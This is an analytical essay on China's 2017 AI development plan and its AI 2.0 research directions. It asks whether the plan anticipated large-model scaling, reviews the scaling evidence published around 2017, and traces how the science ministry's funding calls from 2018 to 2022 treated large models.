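Two of the near matches depend on how one reads the English translation by Creemers and colleagues. It has "common AI data models", but "common" probably translates *tongyong*, which also means "general", so the plan probably did name general AI, at the end of its list of topics under big-data intelligence. The translation's "deep intensive learning" almost certainly means deep reinforcement learning.

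The plan includes unsupervised learning, or learning without labels, in a list of nine learning methods. The main text also names it as one of three difficult problems on which researchers should focus, beside big-data intelligence and "comprehensive deep reasoning", so at least one drafter clearly thought it was important. The next sentence, however, describes models that go from data to knowledge and from knowledge to decisions. It treats unsupervised learning as a way to obtain knowledge for a decision system, without suggesting that such learning might produce a general system by itself.

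The most striking match is the item on generating text, which describes a language-processing system that understands and writes many languages, in many styles and on many subjects. GPT-3 could partly do this in 2020. But the plan's drafters expected engineers to build such a system differently, using the logic of grammar, symbols for concepts and deep analysis of meaning.

The plan called for small-sample learning, in which machines learn a task from little data, and large models can do this to some extent. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU with five worked examples placed before each question. But it could make use of five examples only because it had already trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A research group funded to reduce the amount of data machine learning needs would probably not have started by collecting as much data as it could find.

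The plan's computing items seem less relevant to scaling when read in context. The plan puts AI supercomputing centres and large-scale training under platforms for hybrid-augmented intelligence, next to online education, nuclear power safety and cars that people and machines drive together. It doesn't specify what the centres should train. A separate passage on infrastructure calls for supercomputing centres to give better support to AI applications. The plan also calls for processors designed for neural networks, which large models do use, and lists them in the same item as brain-inspired chips.

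The plan gave an order of magnitude for the size of knowledge graphs (billions) and crowds (tens of millions of people), but none for a neural network, a body of training text or a training run. Since it included such figures elsewhere, their absence here is hard to attribute to style or to the level of detail expected of a government plan. The drafters expected the benefits of scale to come from recording more facts and involving more people.

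The plan included a principle of concentration. It praised the ability of China's socialist system to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", and it set up one major project. But that project covered all five directions, along with knowledge engines and open-source platforms, so it centralized the administration of research while leaving the research itself spread over many topics.

### Whether AI 2.0 foresaw large models

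A supporter of AI 2.0 could reply that large models ended up doing much of what the programme described, whatever the route.

Cross-media intelligence is the best example of the programme identifying an important property of later systems. The plan called for "cross-medium unified indicators", where "indicators" is probably a translation of a word for representations, and for software that could describe and generate media. Multimodal models, which process text, images and sound together, convert all of these into lists of numbers that one network can handle, which is very close to a unified representation. Pan had worked on the subject since at least 2008, well before most of the industry took an interest. However, the representations in the plan were meant partly for building knowledge graphs and reasoning over them.

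The weaker version of the argument from crowds is that crowd intelligence anticipated human feedback, a method that improves a model by training it on people's preferences among its answers. OpenAI used this method to make GPT-3 more helpful before it released ChatGPT. But it hired only about 40 people to compare answers, while the plan had imagined tens of millions of people solving problems together. The feedback also refined a model that already had most of its abilities.

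In AI 2.0, crowd intelligence meant organising people through incentives, task allocation and platforms for cooperation. Pretraining also draws on a crowd, since hundreds of millions of people wrote the text on the internet, and Wikipedia, one of Pan's own examples of crowd intelligence, became standard training material. But the people whose writing trained GPT-3 had received no tasks or incentives from OpenAI, and most did not know they were contributing. A government that invested in crowd platforms would have been building something that pretraining did not need.

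Hybrid-augmented intelligence resembles the way people use assistants such as ChatGPT. A person asks a question, checks the answer, corrects it and asks again, which keeps a human in the loop, as the plan called for. Pan was right that such partnerships would be useful long before machines could do everything alone. But his prediction was about use and gives little guidance on how to build the assistant, since one based on a knowledge graph would also have had a human in the loop.

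The directions matched later systems best where they described what hospitals, factories and members of the public would want from AI, as one would expect from a programme whose founder thought that demand drove the field. The plan's defenders can reasonably cite this match, because governments need to know about uses as well as methods. The recent interest in agents and robots strengthens their case, since groups of cooperating models and autonomous machines are both close to AI 2.0's themes. But developers generally build these systems on large models, so a country that had prepared only for the uses would still have needed the models.

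Pan and his colleagues have since written about how their ideas fit with large models. *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models* (Wu, 2024), a review with Pan and Zhuang among its 20 authors, attributes several faults of large models to storing knowledge implicitly in their parameters. The models' information goes out of date, they invent facts, and it is hard to follow how they reach an answer. The review recommends adding explicit knowledge from outside and describes several ways to do so.

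During pretraining, engineers can hide the names of important entities more often than other words, so that the model has to learn more about them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Software can also turn links from a knowledge graph into sentences. For instance, the link between ciprofloxacin and warfarin would become "Ciprofloxacin strengthens the effect of warfarin", which the model would read before advising a doctor.

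Other parts of the review follow on from AI 2.0. In its scheme for cooperation, a large model plans a job and calls on small specialised models to carry out the parts. In what it calls co-evolution, many models exchange knowledge and improve one another over time. The review lists brain-like AI and non-transformer neural networks as future directions. It also returns to Pan's idea of cyberspace as a third space.

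These additions can be valuable. Retrieval lets a model use a document written after its training ended, and it lets the user check the source. This supports Pan's old complaint that neural networks lack knowledge people can inspect and correct. Still, the retrieval method the review describes finds related documents, so a developer can use it without building a knowledge graph. Hoffmann and colleagues had treated retrieval as a way to increase the number of tokens a model effectively sees in training, by a factor of about ten in one system.

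Wu and colleagues also give up some of the old position. They write that the logical reasoners of the symbolic period had only a limited number of hand-designed rules and could do poorly on harder scientific problems, so some researchers turned to large neural networks, which store and use more knowledge. Wu, Zhuang and Pan had wanted structured rules to help make AI general in 2017, but by 2024 they were starting from a general model and using explicit knowledge to make it more accurate.

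Earlier that year, Wang and colleagues, writing with Pan, had criticised large models for their opacity and their "insatiable demand" for data and computing. But they acknowledged that visual knowledge is hard to acquire, and proposed to build it with the help of large-scale statistical learning. Explicit knowledge would then depend on the kind of training that AI 2.0 was meant to improve on. In both papers, the main case for explicit knowledge is that it can repair weaknesses in large models. This is a more modest claim than having foreseen large models, and it is much better supported.

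### A funding decision with only the plan

One way to test the defence is to imagine an official at the science ministry in early 2018 who has read the plan closely and knows nothing else about AI. An applicant asks this official for money to train a single transformer of GPT-3's size on internet text.

The fund of 870 million yuan could have paid for the run, which needs about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. At 28 trillion operations a second per chip, a plausible working rate for the best training chips then on sale, 1,000 chips would take about 130 days. Renting them at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour would cost between $4.7 million and $9.4 million, or roughly 32 million to 64 million yuan. That is about what the major project's 2018 guide offered for an average research task. Staff, data collection and failed attempts could easily have doubled the bill, but the fund would still have covered it.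 However, few Chinese institutions could have found 1,000 such chips to rent.

An applicant seeking funding for a language model could quote several passages of the plan in support. Its goals include breakthroughs in unsupervised learning and language understanding, support for large-scale training, and exploratory research "where there is no consensus". An official might well agree to fund the model on that basis.

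The model's size would be the main difficulty. OpenAI's first GPT, published that June, had about 117 million parameters, and a proposal for a model like that would have fitted the plan easily. The official would want to know why this applicant needed 1,500 times as many, and the plan contains no justification for it. Because the plan ranks algorithms above hardware, a careful official might tell the applicant to come back with a better algorithm. The proposal would also score badly because the finished model would be hard to interpret, produce no knowledge graph, and have no particular hospital, factory or city waiting to use it. A rival proposal to extract medical knowledge from patient records would have matched the plan's wording far better for the same money.

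With the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, the applicant could at least have promised that 1,500 times the parameters would cut the error by about 43 per cent, given enough data. An official might still have asked what a lower error was good for, but they would have had a specific figure to discuss. The plan would have allowed the official to approve a run on this scale, but it gave no reason to choose one because it lacked a measured relation between size and error. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published evidence of such a relation for earlier kinds of neural network in December 2017, five months after the plan came out.

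## What could have been known in 2017

Baidu published its measurements too late to influence the plan. Separating the drafters' errors from hindsight requires knowing what they could have read by July 2017 and how other informed people interpreted the same evidence.

### Results published before the plan

Six months before the plan came out, Google researchers had built networks with nearly as many parameters as GPT-3. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) described models with up to 137 billion parameters. Their design, a mixture of experts, puts many small networks called experts into one layer. For each word, another small network picks a few experts, for example 4 out of 4,096, and only those run. The number of parameters can therefore grow without more arithmetic per word.

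On a benchmark of about 830 million words of news, a model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24 per cent lower than an ordinary network that did the same amount of arithmetic. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model treats as equally likely to come next, so lower is better. The gains diminished above a billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the models had too little training text, so they ran a similar test on 100 billion words from Google News. Perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion parameters, where it was 39 per cent lower than the ordinary network's, but rose at 137 billion.

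The results from Shazeer and colleagues were good evidence that larger models perform better if the training text grows with them. They wrote that their goal was "a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus", and that adding hardware should be enough to reach it. They also trained one model on twelve translation tasks, and it beat separate models for each task on eight of them. But it had about 30 times as many parameters as each separate model, so the test doesn't show that learning the tasks together caused the improvement.

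These models were further from GPT-3 than their parameter counts suggest. The news models did about 8 million multiplications and as many additions per word, so training on 100 billion words took something like 5 × 10^18 operations, leaving out the output layer. GPT-3 took over 60,000 times as many. Shazeer and colleagues also tested only next-word prediction and translation, so readers had no sign that such a model might pass exams.

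In April 2017 OpenAI published evidence that a network trained to predict text could learn a skill it had not been trained for. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte, usually a single character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month on four graphics chips. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9 per cent. On another set of film reviews, a simple classifier built on the network beat every earlier system after training on a few hundred labelled examples.

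OpenAI's network worked without structured rules, such as rules about the word "but". Three months earlier, Zhuang, Wu and Chen had recommended an approach that would have added them.

However, the same paper reported discouraging results on reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Accuracy rose by only a little over 1 per cent as the number of labelled examples increased ten-thousandfold, and a simple method based on common word sequences did slightly better. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and attributed it partly to the training text, which consisted of product reviews that rarely discuss hospitality or atmosphere. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that a network learns from raw text only what the text is about. That was roughly correct, and OpenAI later got round this limit by training on text that covered a very wide range of subjects.

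The transformer paper followed in June. Noam Shazeer, first author of the mixture-of-experts paper, was also one of its authors, yet Vaswani and colleagues wrote little about size. They compared several versions of their model and remarked in passing that "bigger models are better". Translation scores rose from 24.5 BLEU at 28 million parameters to 26.4 for the largest model, which had 213 million parameters but also trained for three times as many steps. Their stated plans didn't mention larger models; they were to try images, audio and video and to make text generation less sequential.

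In the same month as the plan, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues published *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They pointed out that models and chips for image recognition had improved greatly since 2012, while the biggest data set had stayed the same size. They trained models on 300 million images and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain.

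A drafter who followed this research could have known that larger models and more data were improving results in several fields. To expect something like GPT-3, the drafter would have had to combine Google's parameter counts, OpenAI's training method and the transformer's speed within a few weeks of the transformer's publication. None of these papers proposed combining them.

### Baidu's measurements

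Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that better network designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany". They therefore studied the other two ways to improve a system, more data and more compute, which a company can plan.

For each task they took one or more leading network designs and shuffled the training data. They cut out samples of increasing size, each about twice as large as the one before, so that the largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each sample they searched for the size of network that made the smallest error on data held back for testing. The project used about 50 years of graphics-chip time. They then fitted this formula, in which m is the amount of training data and α and β are constants for each task:

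error = α × m^β

| Task | Fitted exponent (β) | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times as much |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes the curves continue that far. Hestness and colleagues expected each curve to have three parts. With very little data, a network only guesses, as the image recognisers did with fewer than about 25 pictures per category. The error then falls along the fitted curve, and eventually it should flatten at a level that more data can't reduce. None of the real tasks had reached that level. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four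 times the data would halve the error, and the real systems improved much more slowly than that.

Baidu measured how error fell as training data grew, and two quite different designs for predicting words had nearly the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This fits poorly with the 2017 plan, which made algorithms the core and hardware the foundation. By Baidu's measurements, engineers should be able to forecast the gains from more data and faster chips, but not the gains from a new algorithm. Algorithms still mattered, because the curve for words is so shallow that a design which lowers the error by 5 per cent is worth slightly more than doubling the data.

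The best network size also grew predictably with the amount of data. For word-level language models, ten times the data called for about five times the parameters. This is closer than OpenAI's 2020 advice to DeepMind's 2022 recommendation, which was to grow parameters and data equally. However, Baidu had looked for the best model for a given amount of data rather than a given amount of compute.

Even with this table, a ministry might not have backed language models. Their error fell the most slowly as data grew, and Hestness and colleagues warned that they would need "significantly more data" to improve much. A planner looking for the largest gains from more data would have chosen images and speech, where about ten times the data halves the error. The case for language depends on whether a small fall in prediction error makes a model better at many other tasks, which Baidu didn't test. Its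 researchers trained separate networks for each task, and none was a transformer. They trained their word models on at most about 330 million words, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training text.

Early readers took the paper mainly as practical advice. Clark (2017), in *Import AI*, a newsletter he wrote while working at OpenAI, called the finding useful but in need of experimental validation. He also saw it as a further sign that "compute will become as strategic as data". The Morning Paper's blog review, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (March 2018), advised companies to find a model that suits the problem on a small data set and then scale it up. By 2021, theorists were trying to explain the curves, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cited the paper alongside OpenAI's paper on scaling laws.

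A Chinese company therefore had some of the best early evidence for scaling. The work came from Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab, according to the conference organiser O'Reilly's notice of a talk by Hestness. But *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) lists the head of Baidu Research, Wang Haifeng, among the 27 members of Pan's advisory committee, which the science ministry had announced a month before the paper appeared. Five of the 27 came from companies. Wang was well placed to raise the paper with the committee, but his membership doesn't show that the committee ever discussed it.

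### What other forecasters expected

The US National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), published nine months before China's plan, has seven strategies, and none is to train larger models. It credits much of AI's recent progress to statistical methods, data and processing power, but adds that formal logic, knowledge representation and other fields had advanced too. Its second strategy is collaboration between people and AI, based on the expectation that most systems would work with humans rather than replace them. Pan's hybrid-augmented intelligence was therefore a fairly ordinary idea at the time.

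The American drafters had an excuse that the Chinese drafters lacked. The Americans had been told to focus on research that industry was unlikely to fund, and companies were already paying for larger networks. China's plan set revenue targets for the whole industry and was meant to guide companies as well as laboratories, so its drafters had more need to form a view on what companies should build.

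*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of when researchers expected AI to be able to do various tasks. The survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016. Each question went to a random group of a few dozen respondents.

| Task | Median forecast |
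|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet, better than an expert | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python, a programming language | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 |
| Write a best-selling novel or short story | 2049 |

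By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could write a good school essay and a simple sorting program, so the typical researcher's forecast for those tasks was only two or three years too late. Anyone who read the survey when it was published, two months before the plan, would have expected such abilities well before 2030. But the questions covered each task separately, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected one system to do them all, which is what would have mattered to a government deciding whether to concentrate its compute.

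Survey respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. The median forecast was 28 years among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 among those who had done so in the United States. Pan's view that machines were unlikely to overtake people in general intelligence within 60 years was more cautious than that of most respondents educated in China, many of whom may have been working abroad. These long-range forecasts are unreliable, however. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a logically very similar question, about the automation of all occupations, the answer was 122 years.

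The first foreign analysts of the plan didn't criticise it for neglecting scale either. In August 2017, Creemers and colleagues contrasted it with the American Moon programme, which had one clear objective. This is close to the point about concentration, but they didn't suggest a single objective for AI. Elsa Kania, one of the group, thought China was seeking a paradigm shift in high-level machine learning, brain-inspired AI and quantum-accelerated learning. Her colleagues Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that a Chinese lead in language technology would carry over to other languages, because the data are specific to particular languages and cultures. Large models later learned many languages at once, and Google's twelve-way translation model was an early sign of this.

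They were right about chips, noting that China itself admitted it was far behind. In February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich again named semiconductors as one of China's two main gaps, along with academic theory. They also thought government efforts were "riding a wave" that private companies had started.

### Who bet on scale, and when

Several people who were right about scale have since said they believed in it early. People who are proved right tend to remember their early views as more accurate than they were, so documents from the time are better evidence.

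The idea that errors fall predictably with more data was already old. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found what looked like a power law in results that Michele Banko and Eric Brill published in 2001, using a billion words of text. They found another in Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser, whose errors fell steadily with more training data. Dario Amodei, the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper, later moved to OpenAI and helped lead its work on GPT-3.

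In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues stated the goal of a trillion-parameter model, the clearest written ambition from before the plan. Google's researchers did not report a language model of that size until January 2021. OpenAI's recorded use of computing power for language was tiny in 2017. Its sentiment network took four chips for a month, or about 120 chip-days. By the previous section's estimate, GPT-3 would have taken about 130,000 chip-days on faster chips.

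OpenAI increased its investment in language models in steps. In May 2018, Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Jack Clark and three colleagues published the post "AI and compute" (cited with that date in *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months since 2012. The first GPT followed a month later. GPT-2, in February 2019, was about 13 times as large, and GPT-3, which came after the scaling-law paper, was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. So even the laboratory that gained most from scaling didn't spend much on language models in 2017, but started with a cheap experiment and spent more on the next one after getting an interesting result.

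### Which failure belongs to which years

A national plan could have copied that procedure without predicting GPT-3. By July 2017, there was enough published evidence to justify testing whether networks trained on raw text keep improving as they grow, but the plan didn't include such a test. It did include quantum computing and brain-inspired chips, for which the evidence was no stronger. The test would have been cheap. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour assumed earlier for the best chips, Baidu's 50 years of chip time (about 440,000 hours) would cost $0.7 million to $1.3 million, or about 4.5 million to 9 million yuan. The average research task in the ministry's 2018 guide was worth 54 million yuan.

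It is fair to criticize the 2017 plan for this omission and for ranking algorithms above hardware, but not for missing the transformer or failing to predict when a model like GPT-3 would arrive. American planners, foreign analysts and most researchers gave no such warning either.

From 2018, officials had less excuse each year for not knowing about large-model scaling. Baidu's scaling curves were public before the ministry issued that year's guide for applicants. The first GPT and BERT then showed that what a model learned from general text could carry over to many language tasks, which removed much of the doubt left by the sentiment network. By mid-2020, the scaling-law paper had measured the gains from scale and GPT-3 had demonstrated them. Since the plan allowed for adjustments, officials could have moved money towards large models without writing a new strategy. If they were slow to do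 so, the ministry and its advisers are much more at fault than the plan's drafters.

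## How the plan directed research money from 2018 to 2022

Officials who wanted to move money towards large models would have done so mainly through the major project, the new research fund at the centre of the plan. Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and other academicians had proposed such a fund before the plan was written, when they recommended a national research programme on AI in July 2016. At a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after the plan came out, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, said the central leadership had quickly accepted the recommendation and decided to write a plan and start a major project together. The academy also did much of the preparatory research, so much the same people produced the plan's ideas and the proposal for the fund that paid for them.

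The plan calls its funding arrangement "1 + N". The "1" is the major project, which covers basic theory and technologies with many uses. The "N" stands for existing programmes, including the natural science foundation's grants and state projects on chips and brain science. The science ministry ran the major project through calls for proposals that divided the work into tasks.

### Four calls for proposals

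The ministry's later calls have the same title as its 2018 guide except for the year: *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* and *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*.

| Call | Tasks | State funding (yuan) | Average per task (yuan) | Largest neural network mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 million | 54 million | No size given |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 million | 25 million | Over 100 million parameters, in a task on security testing |
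| 2021 | 21 | 534 million | 25 million | No size given |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 million | 30 million | Over 1 trillion parameters, in a task on compressing models |

Together the four calls offered 2.44 billion yuan, or about $360 million. That is less than 2 per cent of the plan's revenue target for the core AI industry in 2020 alone. Triolo and Goodrich pointed out that companies were also investing heavily on their own. The major project therefore could not determine what the whole country built, but its calls are good evidence of what the ministry thought worth funding.

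All four calls name the five directions as the project's focus in almost the same words, but the tasks changed more. In 2018, at least ten of the 16 tasks clearly belonged to one of the directions, including two on crowd intelligence. No later call had a task on the theory of organising crowds. Applications took up more of the list in later calls, accounting for ten of the 21 tasks in 2021. One of these was an animal disease diagnosis system, which had to cover 400 million chickens and 20 million pigs.

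From 2020 the ministry listed separate targets for nearly every task. A system for marking school exams, for example, had to analyse page layouts with 99 per cent accuracy and be in routine use in at least ten schools. On essays, its agreement with human markers had to reach 99 per cent of the markers' agreement with each other. Such targets make it easy to check whether a project has succeeded, but they also favour systems built for one job. An engineer can estimate in advance how well such a system will read handwriting, whereas scaling laws did not predict how well a large language model would grade essays.

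The rules for applicants had a similar effect. For the 2021 call, the Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) asked for an outline of about 3,000 characters, followed by a full application. A proposal had to cover all of a task's targets, so a group with one strong idea generally had to find partners for the rest. Most projects could include up to ten organisations and ran for three to five years. Many tasks also required matching funds. In 2020 the ministry required at least two yuan for every yuan of state money in applied research and one in chips, but none in basic theory. Applicants would have found this requirement much easier to meet if a company or local government was waiting to use the result.

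From 2020, if the two best proposals for a task scored about equally and took clearly different technical routes, the ministry could fund both and compare them after the first stage. This gave it some protection against choosing the wrong method, but did not help if the task itself was the wrong one.

### A task for a million neurons

The plan had called for brain-inspired computing, and the first task in a draft of the 2020 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, was to develop a new kind of neural network based on the structure and function of the brain. The draft listed the "inherent limitations" of existing networks as dependence on many labelled examples, poor robustness, poor interpretability and high energy use. Researchers were to analyse detailed recordings from the cerebral cortex, work out how its circuits operate, and build networks with features such as memory and sparse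 coding, in which only a few neurons are active at once.

The finished network had to have at least a million neurons. It had to perform ten times better than existing networks on noisy data and match their performance with a tenth of the labelled examples. Its results also had to be interpretable.

A million neurons sounds tiny beside GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but the two figures count different things. Neurons are the units that add up weighted inputs, while most parameters are the weights themselves, so the number of parameters depends on the wiring. A million neurons can have very few parameters or more than GPT-3:

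| How a million neurons are connected | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One filter of nine weights slides over an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so that all the neurons share the same weights | 9 |
| Each neuron has 100 incoming connections with their own weights | 100 million |
| Two layers of 500,000, with every neuron in one connected to every neuron in the other | 250 billion |

The drafters probably intended something like the middle row. Another task in the same draft was a brain-inspired chip with at least 200,000 neurons and 20 million synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, the million-neuron network would have had slightly fewer parameters than the first GPT. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, counting the units in the widest part of each of its 96 layers. The draft's target was therefore about a fifth of GPT-3's size in neurons, but probably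 well under a thousandth of its size in parameters.

The target for labelled examples did not specify a method, and pretraining was already a good way to meet it, as OpenAI's sentiment network had shown in 2017. An applicant could have proposed the same method to the ministry on a larger scale. But the task also required a design based on the brain and results that people could interpret, which limited the choice of method.

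In the final 2020 call, the ministry dropped the cortical recordings and replaced the figure of a million neurons with the words "large-scale". It offered to fund up to four projects, each with no more than two organisations. The new wording gave researchers more freedom, but it set no minimum size for the networks they were to train.

### When large models entered the calls

The 2018 call contains no task on pretrained or large models, and revisions by China's Ministry of Science and Technology moved it slightly away from them. The ministry's draft gave one task the goal of "general" perception and another the goal of a "general" basic model for games with hidden information. In the final text, the ministry removed the word "general" from both and gave the task on neural networks the new goal of overcoming "limits such as big data". It also cut a 17th task, an open-source platform that would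 have scheduled large AI jobs across many machines. An applicant with a large model would have found the passages it changed or cut the most useful, though the ministry may simply have wanted goals that a project could reach in five years.

The 2020 call came closer to large-model scaling, with a task on understanding language. The ministry asked researchers to acquire knowledge from massive amounts of internet text and provide "a general language model" as a tool for other AI research. GPT-3 had the same source of data and the same aim. But the researchers were to analyse meaning with the help of knowledge graphs, including graphs of how events lead to one another. The ministry wanted a tenfold improvement in automatic knowledge acquisition, and human-level results on at least five tasks of the researchers' choice. It didn't mention pretraining or the amount of compute. A team could have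 satisfied much of this with a proposal centred on a pretrained transformer, but it would have had to build the graphs as well.

The next call, in July 2021, came more than a year after GPT-3 and still had no task on large models. Its basic theory tasks were on causal reasoning, continual learning and complex dynamic systems. Lack of news about GPT-3 cannot explain the omission, because in January 2021 a Chongqing science newspaper had listed the model's release among the ten main AI events of 2020, in *盘点2020人工智能十大重要事件* (映寒, 2021).

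The same call did include a chip for training neural networks on a large scale. It had to perform 800 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision while using no more than 300 watts. Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip at the time, had a peak of 312 trillion and used up to 400 watts. The new chips also had to work together in clusters of at least 128 machines with eight chips each. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a cluster of that minimum size could have done all of GPT-3's training arithmetic in about 11 days. However, the ministry wanted the chip chiefly for the networks described in the task, which learn from changing graphs and look up entries in very large tables. Such networks are typical of systems that recommend products or detect fraud.

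The 2022 call was the first to give large models their own task, under the name "foundation models". The ministry issued it on 12 August 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3 and three and a half months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't have prompted it. Researchers had to support the training of models with at least 100 billion parameters on a cluster of 1,000 machines with Chinese chips. They also had to produce a model that handled several kinds of media and led the world on recognised tests. Another task was to shrink models of over a trillion parameters by at least 90 per cent, with less than 1 per cent loss of accuracy, so that phones and other devices could use what the large models had learned.

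The ministry defined size only by parameters, although DeepMind had published its Chinchilla results five months earlier. A Chinese team could have met the target of 100 billion parameters with a model trained on far too little data. The task also kept much of AI 2.0. Researchers had to add knowledge to the model, show that this made it 20 per cent more trustworthy, and study "cognitive architectures" that would make its behaviour easier to explain.

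The ministry had changed how it funded research as well as what it funded. It offered to support up to eight projects for one year each and then continue with the best. Applicants could choose only part of the task. They had to release their methods under open licences, and all would take the same tests on a common platform. OpenAI had reached GPT-3 in much the same way. The plan's framework evidently allowed this approach, and nothing in the five directions had prevented the ministry from using it earlier.

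### What a grant could buy

By the estimate given earlier, renting enough 2018-generation chips to train GPT-3 would have cost 32 million to 64 million yuan. The ministry's grants were mostly smaller. Li Meng announced in May 2020 that 33 major AI projects had started in 2019, according to Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020). If these were the projects from the 2018 call, they received about 26 million yuan each on average. Ten organisations sharing such a grant equally over four years would each have had about 660,000 yuan a year before any matching funds, enough for a few researchers and a small set of graphics chips.

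The 2020 call offered an average of 25 million yuan per task, and most tasks could be split among two or more projects. The call's full 560 million yuan would have covered the computing for roughly 9 to 17 runs of GPT-3's size, so the ministry could have funded one such run in the year OpenAI published GPT-3 and still have funded most of its other tasks. Dividing the money among 22 tasks ruled this out unless several consortia pooled their grants, but each consortium had separate targets to meet.

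By 2022, newer chips did the arithmetic used in training about four times as fast and cost somewhat more to rent, so a run of GPT-3's size might have cost 10 million to 20 million yuan. The ministry didn't publish a budget for the foundation-model task. If the task received an average share, about 29 million yuan, and the ministry funded all eight projects, each would have had 3.6 million. The required matching funds would have raised this to nearly 11 million, enough for about one run at the low estimate, with nothing left for staff or failed attempts. A university would have needed a partner that already owned the chips. Some Chinese companies and Beijing institutes did, and had begun training large models in 2020 and 2021.

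### The natural science foundation's programme

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, one of the "N" in the plan's formula, opened applications in June 2022 for a programme on "explainable and general" AI. *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* credited deep learning with important breakthroughs but listed its faults as poor interpretability, poor robustness, weak theory and a heavy demand for data and computing power. Pan had identified much the same faults in 2016. The foundation wanted researchers to replace existing "black-box algorithms" with methods that combined rules and learning.

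The foundation planned 20 to 25 three-year grants of about 800,000 yuan each and six to eight four-year grants of about 3 million yuan each. The total, 34 million to 44 million yuan, is comparable to the funding for one task in the major project. One topic for the larger grants was a method for text, speech, video and other data that would match the accuracy of existing methods while using one ten-thousandth as many training examples.

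The foundation treated the need for data and compute as a defect to remove, whereas someone who believed in scaling would have tried to supply more of both. It had some good reasons, since a mathematician with 800,000 yuan can't train a large model but can study why large models work, which companies had less reason to fund. The programme covered such questions, including what transformers can represent, how networks behave when they have more parameters than training examples, and how to build knowledge into pretrained models. A country that was also funding large training runs could have used the results. But the programme did little to balance the major project, because until August 2022 that project also favoured explicit knowledge and using little data.

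### The plan's means of correction

The State Council had expected AI to change quickly and gave the ministry several ways to keep up. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, the plan calls for "technology prediction" and for research into where technology and industry are heading. An expert committee was to study "far-sighted and strategic questions" and give advice. The ministry was to hold annual and intermediate evaluations, then make "dynamic adjustment" to its programmes based on their progress and on new trends.

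The plan made forecasting part of the major project's work, but none of the 75 tasks in the four calls is about forecasting AI itself. The ministry may have paid for such studies elsewhere. The plan also mentions prediction in a passage on safety and supervision, which focuses on jobs in the near term and ethics in the long term. Forecasters who followed that passage would have studied the effects of AI more than which methods were likely to work.

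Murphy found that most of the advisory committee's 27 members were academics. Pan led the committee and knew the programme better than anyone, but because he had founded it, the committee was not well placed to conclude that another approach was overtaking his programme.

The first major evaluation took place in 2020. Gong Ke, who took part in it and heads an institute for China's AI strategy, recalled in *China's Path to Artificial Intelligence Development* (Gong, 2024) that it found China's AI developing as planned despite the pandemic. He mentioned good progress in research projects and the creation of 15 open innovation platforms. Looking back from 2024, he also said that a new stage of AI began in 2020, when GPT-3 marked the move from applications that mostly made judgements, such as recognising what was in an image, to large models that generate content.

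Both findings could be right. One of the plan's targets for 2020 was "important progress" in the five directions, and launching projects and opening platforms counted towards it regardless of what OpenAI did. The target of drawing level with the world's best did require comparing China with other countries, but it covered the whole field, including image and speech recognition, where Chinese companies were very strong. An evaluation against these targets would show whether the ministry was carrying out the plan. It could hardly show that the plan had the wrong priorities, because it would judge progress by those same priorities.

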